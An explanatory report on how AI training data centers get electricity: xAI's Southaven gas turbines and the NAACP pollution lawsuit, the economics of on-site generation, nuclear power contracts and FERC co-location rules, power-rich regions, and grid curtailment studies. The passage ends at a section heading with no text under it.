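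At the end of August, the company said it had shut down 11 turbines, according to Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*. That was the number the order required it to stop by then. (SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI.) The site kept growing in other ways. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life*, reports that xAI has installed eight turbines made from refurbished jet engines. Musk expected two more data centers to open there, one by the end of November and the other in December, according to Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*.

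### The pollution lawsuit

The Southaven plant is half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP. Neighbors complain of a constant drone. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that a $7 million sound wall has done little to reduce it.

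In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed that turbines of this size fall under a federal emission standard. Thermal drone images in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* showed 15 turbines still running in Southaven without permits.

The NAACP sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act. According to Stan (2026), *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the complaint covers at least 27 turbines totaling at least 495 MW. It alleges that they could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. A gas plant of this type normally needs a full federal pollution review if it could emit 250 tons a year. The alleged figure rose to over 5,000 tons a year as the plant grew, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

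In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. Judge Debra Brown's court refused on October 19. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources". She accepted that the state had told xAI they were exempt, but held that the state's opinion did not bind the court. Her ruling weakens the July order, in which the state agreed that xAI had not violated Mississippi's permit rules.

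The lawsuit can now proceed, but neither October ruling requires any turbines to shut down. If the NAACP wins, other developers may lose the fastest way to start, which is to bring in generators on trailers and get permits for a permanent plant later.

### Turbines, piston engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. Aeroderivative turbines are essentially jet engines fixed to the ground, while industrial turbines are simpler and designed for use on land. Piston engines work like car engines but can be 14 meters long. Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they emit far less smog-causing pollution.

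Most figures in this table come from Pandey and colleagues, who collected them in December 2025:

| Type | Size of one unit | Delivery and installation | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months, then 2–4 weeks | about 33–40% | $1,700–2,000 |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months, then a few weeks | lower than aeroderivatives | $1,500–1,800 |
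| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months, including up to 10 to install large ones | better than turbines at part load | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | weeks to install | about 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 |

The turbine efficiency is an estimate based on large combined-cycle plants, which reach 60%, or 1.5 to 1.8 times the efficiency of a turbine alone. Such a plant uses less fuel per unit of electricity than any of the small machines, but takes about two years to build after its turbines arrive.

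Pandey and colleagues observed that orders tended to go to whichever supplier could deliver on time, almost regardless of other specifications. Meta and the pipeline company Williams were building a plant in Ohio with three kinds of industrial turbine and 15 piston engines. This mix makes maintenance harder, but it let them use whatever equipment was available.

Turbines have since become harder to get. By September 2026 manufacturers were sold out until after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. One buyer paid 16% over the original price to take another customer's place in the queue, or 46% over with all costs included. Developers have turned to piston engines because utilities rarely compete for them and more companies can make them. The number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers rose from 12 to 22 in a year.

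### Spare units and load swings

The American grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, which leaves roughly six hours of outages a year. It is this reliable because when one of its thousands of generators fails, others can replace the lost power. An isolated plant needs its own spare generators, and how many it needs depends on the size of each one.

Pandey and colleagues consider a data center that needs 200 MW. With 11 MW piston engines, it might install 26, or 286 MW. Normally 23 of them run at about 80% of their maximum output. If one fails, the other 22 raise their output slightly, and the remaining three cover maintenance or serve as a reserve. With 30 MW turbines, it might install nine, or 270 MW. Seven run near full output, the eighth starts if one fails, and the ninth covers maintenance. The largest turbines produce about 400 MW each, so a site that relied on one would need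 a second of the same size as backup.

One drawback of small units is the amount of servicing. A 2 GW plant might need 500 engines, and if each needed minor servicing every 2,000 hours, staff would do about 40 services a week.

OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW of IT power and a planned 2.3 GW of piston engines. Most of the difference is for cooling on the hottest days, and spare engines account for 10% to 17%. Training needs fewer spares than serving customers does, because large GPU clusters fail often enough that developers already plan for interruptions. A developer can therefore start training on an on-site plant with little redundancy and wait for a grid connection before offering a service that must always be available.

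Training is also hard on generators because its power demand changes rapidly. Holbrook and colleagues report that demand at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. These swings twist the shaft between a turbine and its generator back and forth, which wears it out. They can also push a turbine below about half its maximum output, where it burns fuel less cleanly and may exceed the emissions its permit allows.

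xAI responded by installing 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries. When the GPUs pause together, the batteries absorb the surplus power, and when the GPUs start again, the batteries supply the surge. The turbines can then run at a nearly steady output. Other plants use flywheels, heavy spinning wheels that can store or release power for 5 to 30 seconds.

Owen goes further than the other accounts, claiming that the swings were destroying the turbines and forced xAI back onto the grid. Pandey and colleagues describe grid power as part of xAI's plan from the start, with the turbines as a bridge.

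Batteries cannot do everything a spinning generator does. During a short circuit, an engine or turbine delivers 5 to 10 times its normal current, which trips the circuit breakers. Batteries and fuel cells deliver at most about twice their normal current, which may be too little to trip the breakers. A site that is isolated from the grid and has no engines or turbines therefore needs additional equipment to interrupt short circuits.

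### What a year's head start is worth

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compared the main ways to power a training site across the continental United States. The model site has 100,000 GPUs and needs up to 131 MW. The options were a grid connection, an isolated gas plant with diesel backup, and two layouts of solar panels and batteries. In the main comparison, the on-site plants had to meet the site's full demand for at least 99% of the hours in a year.

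They calculated the cost of each kilowatt-hour over the life of the project, then added the value of the computing lost while the site waited for power. They valued each idle GPU at $2.40 an hour, the market rent for an H100. Solar with batteries took two years to build, gas took about four including turbine delivery, and a grid connection took 2.5 to 5 depending on the state.

On their numbers, a developer might accept expensive power to start sooner. At $2.40 an hour each, 100,000 GPUs bring in about $2.1 billion a year. At a constant 131 MW, they would use 1.15 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If grid power costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and on-site power costs 27 cents, the study's figure for the cheaper solar layout in West Texas, on-site power adds about $240 million a year. If it also lets the developer start a year sooner, the revenue from that year would cover the added cost for almost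 nine years.

This calculation favors on-site power because it assumes the developer has already bought the GPUs and they would otherwise sit idle. A developer that expects its power to be late can buy them later. If a GPU costs $30,000 and lasts five years, owning it costs $6,000 a year, compared with about $21,000 in rent. Subtracting the cost of ownership leaves the head start worth at most $1.5 billion, and less after paying for servers and buildings. Even so, $1.5 billion would cover the extra power cost for about six years.

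The value of time could be higher or lower than the study assumed. The rent it used works out to about $16 billion a year per gigawatt. Pandey and colleagues use $10 billion to $12 billion, while Holbrook and colleagues think a gigawatt used to answer customers' requests can bring in $100 billion a year. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an on-site plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt, which would take 18 days to earn back at their figure or five to six months at Pandey and colleagues' figure. Either way, the plant's cost is a small part of the decision. These figures are only a rough guide to the value of time for a training run, which earns nothing until it produces a model that somebody will pay for.

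They may also explain why the threat of fines did not slow xAI down. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Over a year, that is $45 million if the court counts one violation a day, or $1.2 billion if it counts each of the 27 turbines separately. A year of computing at a site like the study's would be worth about $4 billion, even if only half of the 495 MW in the complaint reached it.

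When Newkirk and colleagues included the value of time, solar with batteries was the cheapest option in 85% of locations and the grid in nearly all the rest. Without it, the grid was usually cheapest. The solar plants in these results used direct current throughout, so they needed no inverters, which lowered costs by 18% on average. If a gas plant took only three years, solar was cheapest in 56% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

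Developers are mostly buying gas, which seems to contradict the study. A likely reason is that the study modeled only new gas turbines, not piston engines, fuel cells or rented machines. Pandey and colleagues put the wait for piston engines at 15 to 24 months, no longer than the study allows for solar, and rented turbines can arrive sooner. The study also estimated the wait for a grid connection from the queue for power plants, which may be longer or shorter than the wait for a data center.

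Nobody has yet built a solar plant for an isolated site of this size. The data center company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small plant in Nevada, with 12 MW of solar panels, used car batteries and the grid as backup. The system supplied power 99.2% of the time over seven months. The cost of a larger plant would depend heavily on the site's worst cloudy spell. Newkirk and colleagues compared two places with almost the same yearly sunshine and found a cost of 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in western Colorado and 61 cents in foggy northern California.

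### Permits and pipelines

The air permit a US plant needs depends on how much it could emit if it ran at full output all year. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a gas plant with good pollution controls reaches the 250-ton limit for nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW. A gigawatt plant would exceed that limit and normally need the full review, which can take years. The limit is much lower where the air is already polluted, and is 25 tons in Dallas and Houston.

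Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which will supply computing to OpenAI, shows how permitting can change a power plant's whole design. The developer first proposed two separate turbine plants and promised to keep each one's emissions just below 250 tons. One could have emitted 521 tons, and the developer offered to limit it to 248.9. State officials doubted that they could enforce a limit so close to 250. After 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons a year. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the new permit process, and on September 1 it refused to let the process resume.

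Project Jupiter also lacks a pipeline, although its developer left the grid to avoid delays. Its gas supply was due on August 15, 2026, but the pipeline company still had no approved route by then. The company now aims for February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and enough for all 2.45 GW of fuel cells only in mid-2028, about two years after the original date.

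America has plenty of gas, but a power plant needs a pipeline with enough spare capacity to deliver it every day and a contract that guarantees the supply. At another planned campus, the developer has contracted for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 MW of piston engines, but its permit application covers 5,230 MW. At the same rate, a 5 GW plant would use a billion cubic feet a day. That would fill a 36-inch pipeline like the one under construction in Louisiana for the utility plants that will power a Meta campus. The Louisiana pipeline is only about 13 miles long but will take 19 months from the federal application to the first gas.

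Texas makes this easier because a pipeline that stays within the state needs approval mainly from a state commission, so some data center developers build their own. But they usually cannot force landowners to sell, and one refusal can require a new route.

An on-site plant also needs transformers and switchgear, which are in short supply for the grid too. Piston engines need electricians, whom the same developer is trying to hire for the data center. Going off-grid therefore shortens only some of the waits described earlier.

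### Orders and running plants

In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. That same month OpenAI and Oracle ordered the 2.3 GW of generators for Shackelford County. By June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that many leading developers were planning on-site plants of 5 GW or more in Texas, but considered only a few of the proposed campuses of that size credible. They forecast that on-site power would supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

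Announced plans are the weakest evidence for this forecast. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counts 46 data centers, totaling 56 GW, that plan to generate their own power. Firm orders are better evidence because they bind the buyers. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of equipment on firm order for AI sites, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter. At Shackelford's ratio of generators to computers, 75 GW would support about 46 GW of IT power.

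Far less is running, about 3 GW of IT power according to Holbrook and colleagues, who give that number both for September and as a forecast for the end of the year. They expected Shackelford to start "imminently". Even a firm order may not lead to a plant, and some buyers have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them. Lenders often want a customer contract before they lend, while customers want a credible schedule, which the developer can't offer until it has paid for the equipment.

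SemiAnalysis published both the forecast and the order count. It expects new American data centers to total 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If the total for 2028 is about halfway between those figures, on-site plants would have to support more than 25 GW of new data centers that year, at least eight times what they supported in late 2026. The orders are large enough for that, but developers would also need permits and gas for dozens of large plants within about two years.

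## Nuclear power deals and when their electricity arrives

While xAI was bringing gas turbines to Southaven, other technology companies were signing nuclear contracts lasting about 20 years. Some bought the output of running plants, and a few of those contracts also pay for upgrades that raise it. Some paid to restart closed plants, and some backed reactors not yet built. The deals total many gigawatts, but other customers already use much of that electricity, and most of the rest will arrive after 2030.

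### Amazon's plan to plug into a power plant

The Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania has two reactors of 1,260 MW each. In March 2024 its majority owner, Talen Energy, announced the sale of a neighboring 960 MW data center campus to Amazon, with a long-term power supply from the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* (2024). The campus would connect directly to the plant instead of drawing power from the public grid.

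The grid operator PJM already had permission to allow 300 MW of direct supply, and in June 2024 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to raise this to 480 MW. According to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), PJM had found that the campus could not take more than 480 MW without grid upgrades, because diverting so much of the plant's output would affect deliveries elsewhere. Even with approval, Amazon would have had only half of the 960 MW until the grid was upgraded.

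The utilities Exelon and American Electric Power objected that the campus would rely on the grid without paying for it. A nuclear plant needs grid power to operate, and the grid keeps the plant's voltage and frequency steady. If a reactor stopped, the campus might draw grid power or switch to the other reactor, whose capacity the region was counting on. One of the reactors stopped in November 2023, and the campus drew grid power for several hours. Talen said it had paid for that power and then installed equipment to disconnect the campus automatically.

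The utilities estimated that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers. They calculated this from what a 480 MW customer running at 98% of its maximum would pay for delivery and related charges, about 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Talen replied that this was revenue the local utility, PPL, would not receive, and that other customers' bills would not rise because PPL had built nothing for the campus. PPL also thought the estimate was too high.

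The campus would still have benefited from a grid that other customers pay for, although Talen was right that missing out on a new contributor is different from taking on a new cost. Even PJM, which had filed the request, told a Maryland hearing that any data center connected this way benefits from the transmission system. The charges were small for an AI company. On Pandey and colleagues' figure of at least $10 billion a year per gigawatt of computing, $140 million is less than 3% of what 480 MW could earn in a year.

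### The refusal and the new contract

FERC rejected the request on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one, because PJM had not shown that this connection needed special terms. PJM had taken many of the terms from general guidance, and other companies wanted similar deals. FERC did not rule on the dispute over costs. Willie Phillips, the chairman, dissented, calling the decision a step backward for reliability and national security. FERC upheld the rejection in April 2025, according to Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement* (2025).

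The 300 MW that FERC had already allowed remained in place. In June 2025 Talen Energy (2025) announced a new contract for 1,920 MW through 2042, twice the size of the original campus. The plant sells its output through the grid, PPL delivers it, and Amazon pays the transmission charges. Amazon can also use the power at other sites in Pennsylvania. Talen planned to move the existing 300 MW to this arrangement in spring 2026 and to reach the full amount by 2032.

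Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* puts the contract's value at $18 billion over 17 years. The new arrangement did not need FERC's approval, according to Energy Central's *Talen to sell Amazon 1.9 GW from Susquehanna nuclear plant*. Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026) shows that Talen was still counting on the contract for its long-term income in November 2026.

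Amazon gave up the direct connection and got a larger contract, but a contract for a plant's output does not guarantee that the grid can deliver it. PPL still has to bring the power to each data center, and any site far from the plant needs its own connection. A training run could benefit more from 480 MW at one campus than from 1,920 MW spread across a state.

### FERC's rules for data centers at power plants

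FERC's refusal left other developers without clear rules. By November 2024, companies had asked PJM to study nearly 8.5 GW of data centers and other large users planned at power plants, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled unanimously that PJM's existing rules were unreasonable because they did not make clear what such users would pay or what service they would get. The order covers only PJM, though the law firm Akerman expected national rules to follow, according to its *FERC Directs PJM to Establish New Rules and Guidelines for Co-Located Load*.

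FERC told PJM to offer four kinds of grid service:

- **Full network service.** The grid serves the data center like any other large customer and bills it for its entire demand, including what the neighboring plant supplies.
- **Interim service.** A data center that has asked for full service can start before the necessary grid upgrades are complete, but the grid does not guarantee its supply until then.
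- **Firm contract demand.** The data center reserves a fixed amount of guaranteed power from the grid.
- **Non-firm contract demand.** The data center arranges a fixed amount that the grid supplies only when it has room.

Suppose a 500 MW data center gets 400 MW from the nuclear plant next door. It could reserve just 100 MW from the grid, as long as it cut its demand to that level whenever the plant stopped. This partly answers the utilities' objection, since the data center pays for the grid service it reserves. It also gives developers some of what Talen wanted, because they don't have to buy grid service for their whole demand.

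FERC issued the order more than a year after the Susquehanna refusal and left the prices and terms of the two contract-demand services to further proceedings in 2026. The order can shorten the wait for a connection, but a data center that takes power from an existing plant still leaves less for other customers. FERC therefore also asked PJM to report on its plans for adding power plants faster.

### Meta's contract with a plant that might have closed

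In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years. According to Constellation, the plant's owner, the contract covers 1,121 MW and starts in June 2027. Only 30 MW of this is new, from an upgrade. The plant was already supplying the rest to the grid.

The Clinton plant's owner had planned to close it in 2017 after years of losses, but Illinois subsidized it into 2027, according to CBS News. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, argued that supporting a plant like this has as much impact as finding a new source of energy, Utility Dive reported. If the plant would otherwise have closed in 2027, Meta's contract preserves over a gigawatt of generating capacity.

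But Clinton's prospects had improved since 2017. Electricity demand was rising again and technology companies were competing for nuclear power, so another buyer might well have kept the plant open. In October 2026, for instance, Oracle agreed to buy power from the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). Counting only Clinton's 30 MW as new supply is therefore more cautious.

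### Restarts and upgrades

In September 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract that will let Constellation restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. The unit closed for financial reasons in 2019; the 1979 accident happened in Unit 2. It will supply about 835 MW. The contract is partly for environmental accounting, since Microsoft will use the power to match the consumption of its data centers on the PJM grid with carbon-free energy. It does not reserve the power for any one data center.

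Constellation first planned to restart the reactor in 2028. Although the plant had supplied the same grid for decades, PJM had to study its return, and the company expected the review to last until early 2028, according to Utility Dive. After FERC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each approved a request from Constellation in the second quarter of 2026, Dominguez expected a restart in the second half of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026).

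Google made a similar deal with NextEra for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which closed in 2020. Energy Digital (2026) gives the plant's capacity as 615 MW. When the companies announced the deal in 2025, they were aiming to reopen the plant in early 2029.

An "uprate" increases the output of a running reactor, for example by replacing its turbines or control systems. In October 2026, Google agreed to finance uprates totaling 890 MW at 11 of Constellation's reactors. Corio (2026), in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, compares this to adding a large new reactor and expects the work to be finished before the end of 2032. A few days earlier, Amazon had signed a contract supporting another 190 MW at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland (Constellation, 2026). The two deals total almost 1.1 GW, according to *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton,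 2026).

Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the Google deal at $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per added kilowatt. That is close to Holbrook and colleagues' figure of $5,000 per kilowatt for on-site gas plants, and a reactor needs no gas pipeline. But gas plants can supply electricity much sooner. xAI's turbines at Southaven took months, while the 890 MW of uprates could take six years.

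### New reactors

In October 2024 Google agreed to buy up to 500 MW from small reactors designed by Kairos Power, with the first due by 2030 and the rest by 2035. The first plant, in Tennessee, is supposed to supply only 50 MW.

In the same month, Amazon invested $500 million in another reactor developer, X-energy, with a goal of building 5 GW by 2039. KTVU's *Meta inks nuclear power deal with Constellation Energy* describes this as a deal to construct the 5 GW, but at the price of Google's uprates, $500 million would buy only about 100 MW. The first project, in Washington State, would have 320 MW and open in the 2030s.

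In January 2026, Meta announced three nuclear power agreements that it said could support up to 6.6 GW by 2035. About a third comes from two operating plants in Ohio owned by Vistra, and another 433 MW from uprates (increases in a reactor's output) due in the early 2030s. The remaining 4 GW would come from new reactors. TerraPower would build up to eight, the first two as early as 2032, and Oklo would build 1.2 GW in Ohio in stages, starting as early as 2030.

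None of these reactors was supplying electricity in late 2026, and their schedules leave little room for delay. The last two large reactors completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began operating about seven years late. Small reactors might be quicker to build, but these companies have not yet completed a commercial one.

### What could arrive before 2030

The table adds up the new capacity from these deals. The low case counts only the two restarts. The high case adds every upgrade that could plausibly be ready before 2030. Corio expects Google's restarts and uprates to supply nearly 25% of a national goal of 5 GW by the end of the decade, or just under 1,250 MW. Subtracting Duane Arnold's 615 MW leaves at most about 635 MW from uprates.

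| Source of new electricity | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island Unit 1 (Microsoft) | 835 MW | 835 MW |
| Duane Arnold (Google) | 615 MW | 615 MW |
| Google's uprates | 0 | 635 MW |
| Calvert Cliffs uprate (Amazon) | 0 | 190 MW |
| Clinton uprate (Meta) | 0 | 30 MW |
| Meta's Vistra uprates and all new reactors | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,450 MW** | **2,305 MW** |

The largest training run in 2030 is forecast to need 4 to 16 GW. Even in the high case, all the new nuclear electricity together would cover only 58% of 4 GW, or 14% of 16 GW. Four companies would share that electricity, and the plants are in several states. Google would have the most, at 1,250 MW, which is less than a third of 4 GW.

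Counting Clinton's whole output as saved would raise the high case to about 3.4 GW, still short of 4 GW. A delay at either of the two restarting plants would lower the total considerably, since those plants make up most of it.

### Can reassigned power still allow a larger run?

A developer that outbids other customers for an existing plant's output could, in principle, train a larger model even if the country generated no more electricity. Dominguez made a broader version of this point in August 2026, when he argued that existing plants could serve data centers quickly and that waiting to build new ones first would "hand over the keys to China". His company sells power from existing plants, but he is right that using them avoids years of construction.

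The argument is strongest for a direct connection, which puts a large block of power at one site. A direct connection at Susquehanna would have supplied 480 MW at first, about three times what Grok 4's training run used, and possibly 960 MW after grid upgrades. When a plant sells through the grid, the data center still depends on local lines and on the region having enough firm capacity to replace what other customers lose. PJM was already short of capacity in its 2025 auction.

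Talen has promised Amazon the full 1,920 MW only by 2032. If Amazon could bring all of it to one campus, that would be enough for the 1 to 2 GW training run that EPRI and Epoch AI forecast for 2028, but by 2032 a run would need many times more if the trend continued.

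## Finding spare room on the existing grid: power-rich regions and flexible connections

A developer that signs a nuclear contract still needs the local grid to deliver the electricity. Some developers have therefore looked for regions where the grid already has spare capacity, and others have offered to cut their demand during the few hours when capacity runs short.

### Abilene and Louisiana

For a training campus, a region is power-rich if its plants produce more than local customers use and its lines can carry the surplus to one site. Quick permits also matter, because the surplus may be gone before a slow authority approves the project.

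West Texas has a surplus because of its wind farms. Texas spent about $7 billion on roughly 3,600 miles of high-voltage lines, finished around the start of 2014, to carry wind power to its cities. Developers then built so many wind farms that the lines can't carry all their power on windy days. At those times the local price of electricity can fall below zero, and some turbines have to stop. A data center in Abilene can use this power before it reaches the congested lines. Texas counties also have no general authority to zone land, which removes one common source of delay.

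Lancium, which developed OpenAI's Abilene site, began preparing it before the AI boom and expected Bitcoin miners to be among its customers. The campus was quick to build partly because work on the grid connection had started years earlier, so a developer starting in West Texas now is unlikely to build as quickly. The region's surplus power is also unreliable, because on a calm evening the campus needs power from elsewhere. It has gas turbines on site.

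Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, had no comparable surplus, so the local utility, Entergy, proposed three new gas plants with a total capacity of about 2.3 GW. Entergy owns both the plants and the lines in its territory, so it could plan them together. It needed approval mainly from one state commission, which granted it in August 2025, less than a year after Entergy applied. Despite Louisiana's plentiful gas and the quick approval, Meta won't get most of its electricity until the plants open.

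West Texas had surplus power before the campus was built, and each new data center leaves less of it for the next. Louisiana's method of building new plants could be repeated for as long as the utility can get turbines and pipelines. It also exposes other customers to more risk, because they may have to help pay for the plants if Meta leaves when its 15-year contract ends.

### The Gulf states and China

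Aschenbrenner expected developers to go to the Middle East if America did not build quickly enough. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and its partners planned to use the first gigawatt. The Emirates have gas, cheap solar power and the 5.6 GW Barakah nuclear plant, whose last reactor opened in 2024. Demand peaks in summer because of air conditioning, so many plants are idle in winter. The state controls the utilities and much of the investment, so it can approve a large project quickly.

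Training in the Gulf also requires the American government to license exports of the most advanced chips. The 2026 Iran war added the risk of attack. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states, and drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. A developer cannot move a gigawatt campus out of range, and ordinary property insurance usually excludes acts of war. Spare power in the Gulf is therefore worth less to a developer than the same amount in Texas, even if it is available sooner.

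China has far more power to spare. It added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, nearly a third of total US capacity. Much of this was solar and wind, so firm capacity grew by less, but the increase was still many times the 15 GW a year that SemiAnalysis estimates for the United States. The Chinese government also steers data centers toward the windy and sunny interior provinces.

Chinese developers are short of chips rather than power. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Chinese-made chips generally do less work per watt, but this matters less where electricity is plentiful. If they did half as much, a run that took 1 GW in America would take 2 GW in China, and China could supply the second gigawatt more easily than it could obtain the better chips. More electricity alone would not allow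 a larger Chinese run, so power is not the binding limit there. Forecasts that power would be the first limit therefore apply to the United States and other countries that have good access to chips but grids that are slow to supply new power.

### Room for 76 GW, with conditions

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) found that average demand across 22 large American grid regions was only 53% of the peak. They then calculated how much new demand these regions could serve without new power plants if the new customers sometimes cut their power use (curtailment).

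They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in regions covering 95% of the country's peak. For each region they found the highest summer and winter demand in those nine years and assumed that the grid could serve that much again. They added the same amount of new demand to every hour. Whenever the total went above the old seasonal peak, the new customers had to cut the excess. The curtailment rate is the energy cut over a year, divided by what the new customers would have used at full power:

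curtailment rate = sum of all hourly cuts ÷ (new demand × 8,760 hours)

Suppose a grid has a peak of 100 GW and gains 10 GW of data centers. If the old demand is above 90 GW for 40 hours a year, by 5 GW on average, the data centers have to cut 200 gigawatt-hours. At full power they would use 87,600, so the rate is 0.23%. Norris and colleagues raised the new demand in each region until the average rate reached a chosen limit:

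| Curtailment rate | Equivalent hours at zero power | New demand the grid could take | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 a year | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 44 a year | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 88 a year | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

The 0.25% in the first row is a share of energy, though people often describe it as switching off for 22 hours a year. The new customers could keep at least half their power in nearly 90% of the affected hours, so the cuts must be spread over at least about 40 hours, on two dozen or more occasions. A data center that can slow down is better suited to this than one that can only switch off.

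The 76 GW is more than the 30 to 60 GW that EPRI thought the whole American AI industry might want in 2030. But unlike the spare capacity in SemiAnalysis's model, it is not available without interruption.

### Local lines and spring maintenance

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and state that it ignores transmission limits. This omission is serious for a training campus, which needs its power at one substation. They found room for 13.3 GW in PJM and 6.5 GW in Texas at the 0.25% rate. A single 5 GW campus would use more than three-quarters of the Texas amount, and the lines to the site would have to carry all 5 GW.

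The method also assumes that a grid can serve its full summer peak in April, May, September and October, which makes those months look easier than they are. Owners usually take plants and lines out of service for maintenance then, because demand has traditionally been low. At a federal conference in October 2026, a PJM planner said that the nearly constant demand of data centers makes spring and autumn harder to manage, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). A data center might have to cut back on a mild April day when several plants are down for maintenance, and the study would not count that cutback.

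Even if the 76 GW estimate was right at the start of 2025, developers may have used a good part of that capacity since. The study's data end in 2024, and SemiAnalysis expected 21 GW of new American data centers in 2026 alone.

Flexibility can still help, because a customer who agrees to use less power when the grid is most strained can sometimes connect before the grid upgrades are finished. Norris and colleagues cite reports of utilities quoting large users waits of 7 to 10 years, so the time saved could be considerable.

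### What a cut does to a training run

At the 0.25% rate, a 100-day run would finish less than a day late even if all 22 full-power hours fell within it. Pandey and colleagues think a gigawatt of computing can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so losing 0.25% of that would cost $25 million to $30 million. Starting a year earlier would earn several hundred times as much.

During a training run, the chips hold the unfinished model in memory, and the developer periodically saves a copy, called a "checkpoint". If the run stops abruptly, it loses all the work done since the last checkpoint. Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices*, criticize earlier studies for assuming that data centers can switch off at any moment. In their model, a training cluster can slow down at any time but can shut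 down only at a checkpoint. On-site batteries make up the shortfall if the grid's limit drops before the next checkpoint. In their simulations, batteries let the data center commit to more work a day ahead and complete more of what it had committed to when power lines were congested.

A battery that only has to last until the next checkpoint can be fairly small. A 1 GW site that saves a checkpoint every half hour would need at most 500 megawatt-hours of storage, compared with 1,700 megawatt-hours to keep running through an average 1.7-hour cut.

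Restarting from a checkpoint after a power cut seems manageable because training runs already do this after hardware failures. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, or almost eight a day. A couple of dozen planned power cuts a year would add little to that, and unlike GPU failures, they can be announced in advance.

Cuts to a data center's power would do more harm if they were frequent. "Connect and manage" means connecting a customer before grid upgrades are complete and limiting its power whenever the lines or power plants can't meet demand. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (Lu and Xu, 2026) simulates a gigawatt-scale site under these terms, using a standard 39-node test grid and Australian market data. Every 15 minutes, the data center requests an amount of power, and the grid operator grants all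 or part of it after checking the limits of its lines and generators. The data center's software has no information about the state of the grid, so it has to learn from experience when cuts are likely.

The site divides its power among a frontier training run, smaller "batch" jobs such as experiments, and customers' requests. The software slows the batch jobs first because delaying the frontier run carries a much higher penalty in the model. With this planning and a battery, curtailment fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, and the site completed 98.1% of its planned frontier training.

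The 2.8% is 11 times the rate behind the 76 GW estimate. The two figures come from very different grids, but Lu and Xu included line limits and Norris and colleagues did not, which is one reason a real site could face more cuts than the national estimate suggests. The 98.1% also depends on having batch jobs to slow down. If one run filled the campus, every cut that the battery couldn't cover would fall on that run. Flexibility is therefore more useful to a developer with a mixed campus than to one training the largest run the site could hold.

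### Trials and the customers' side

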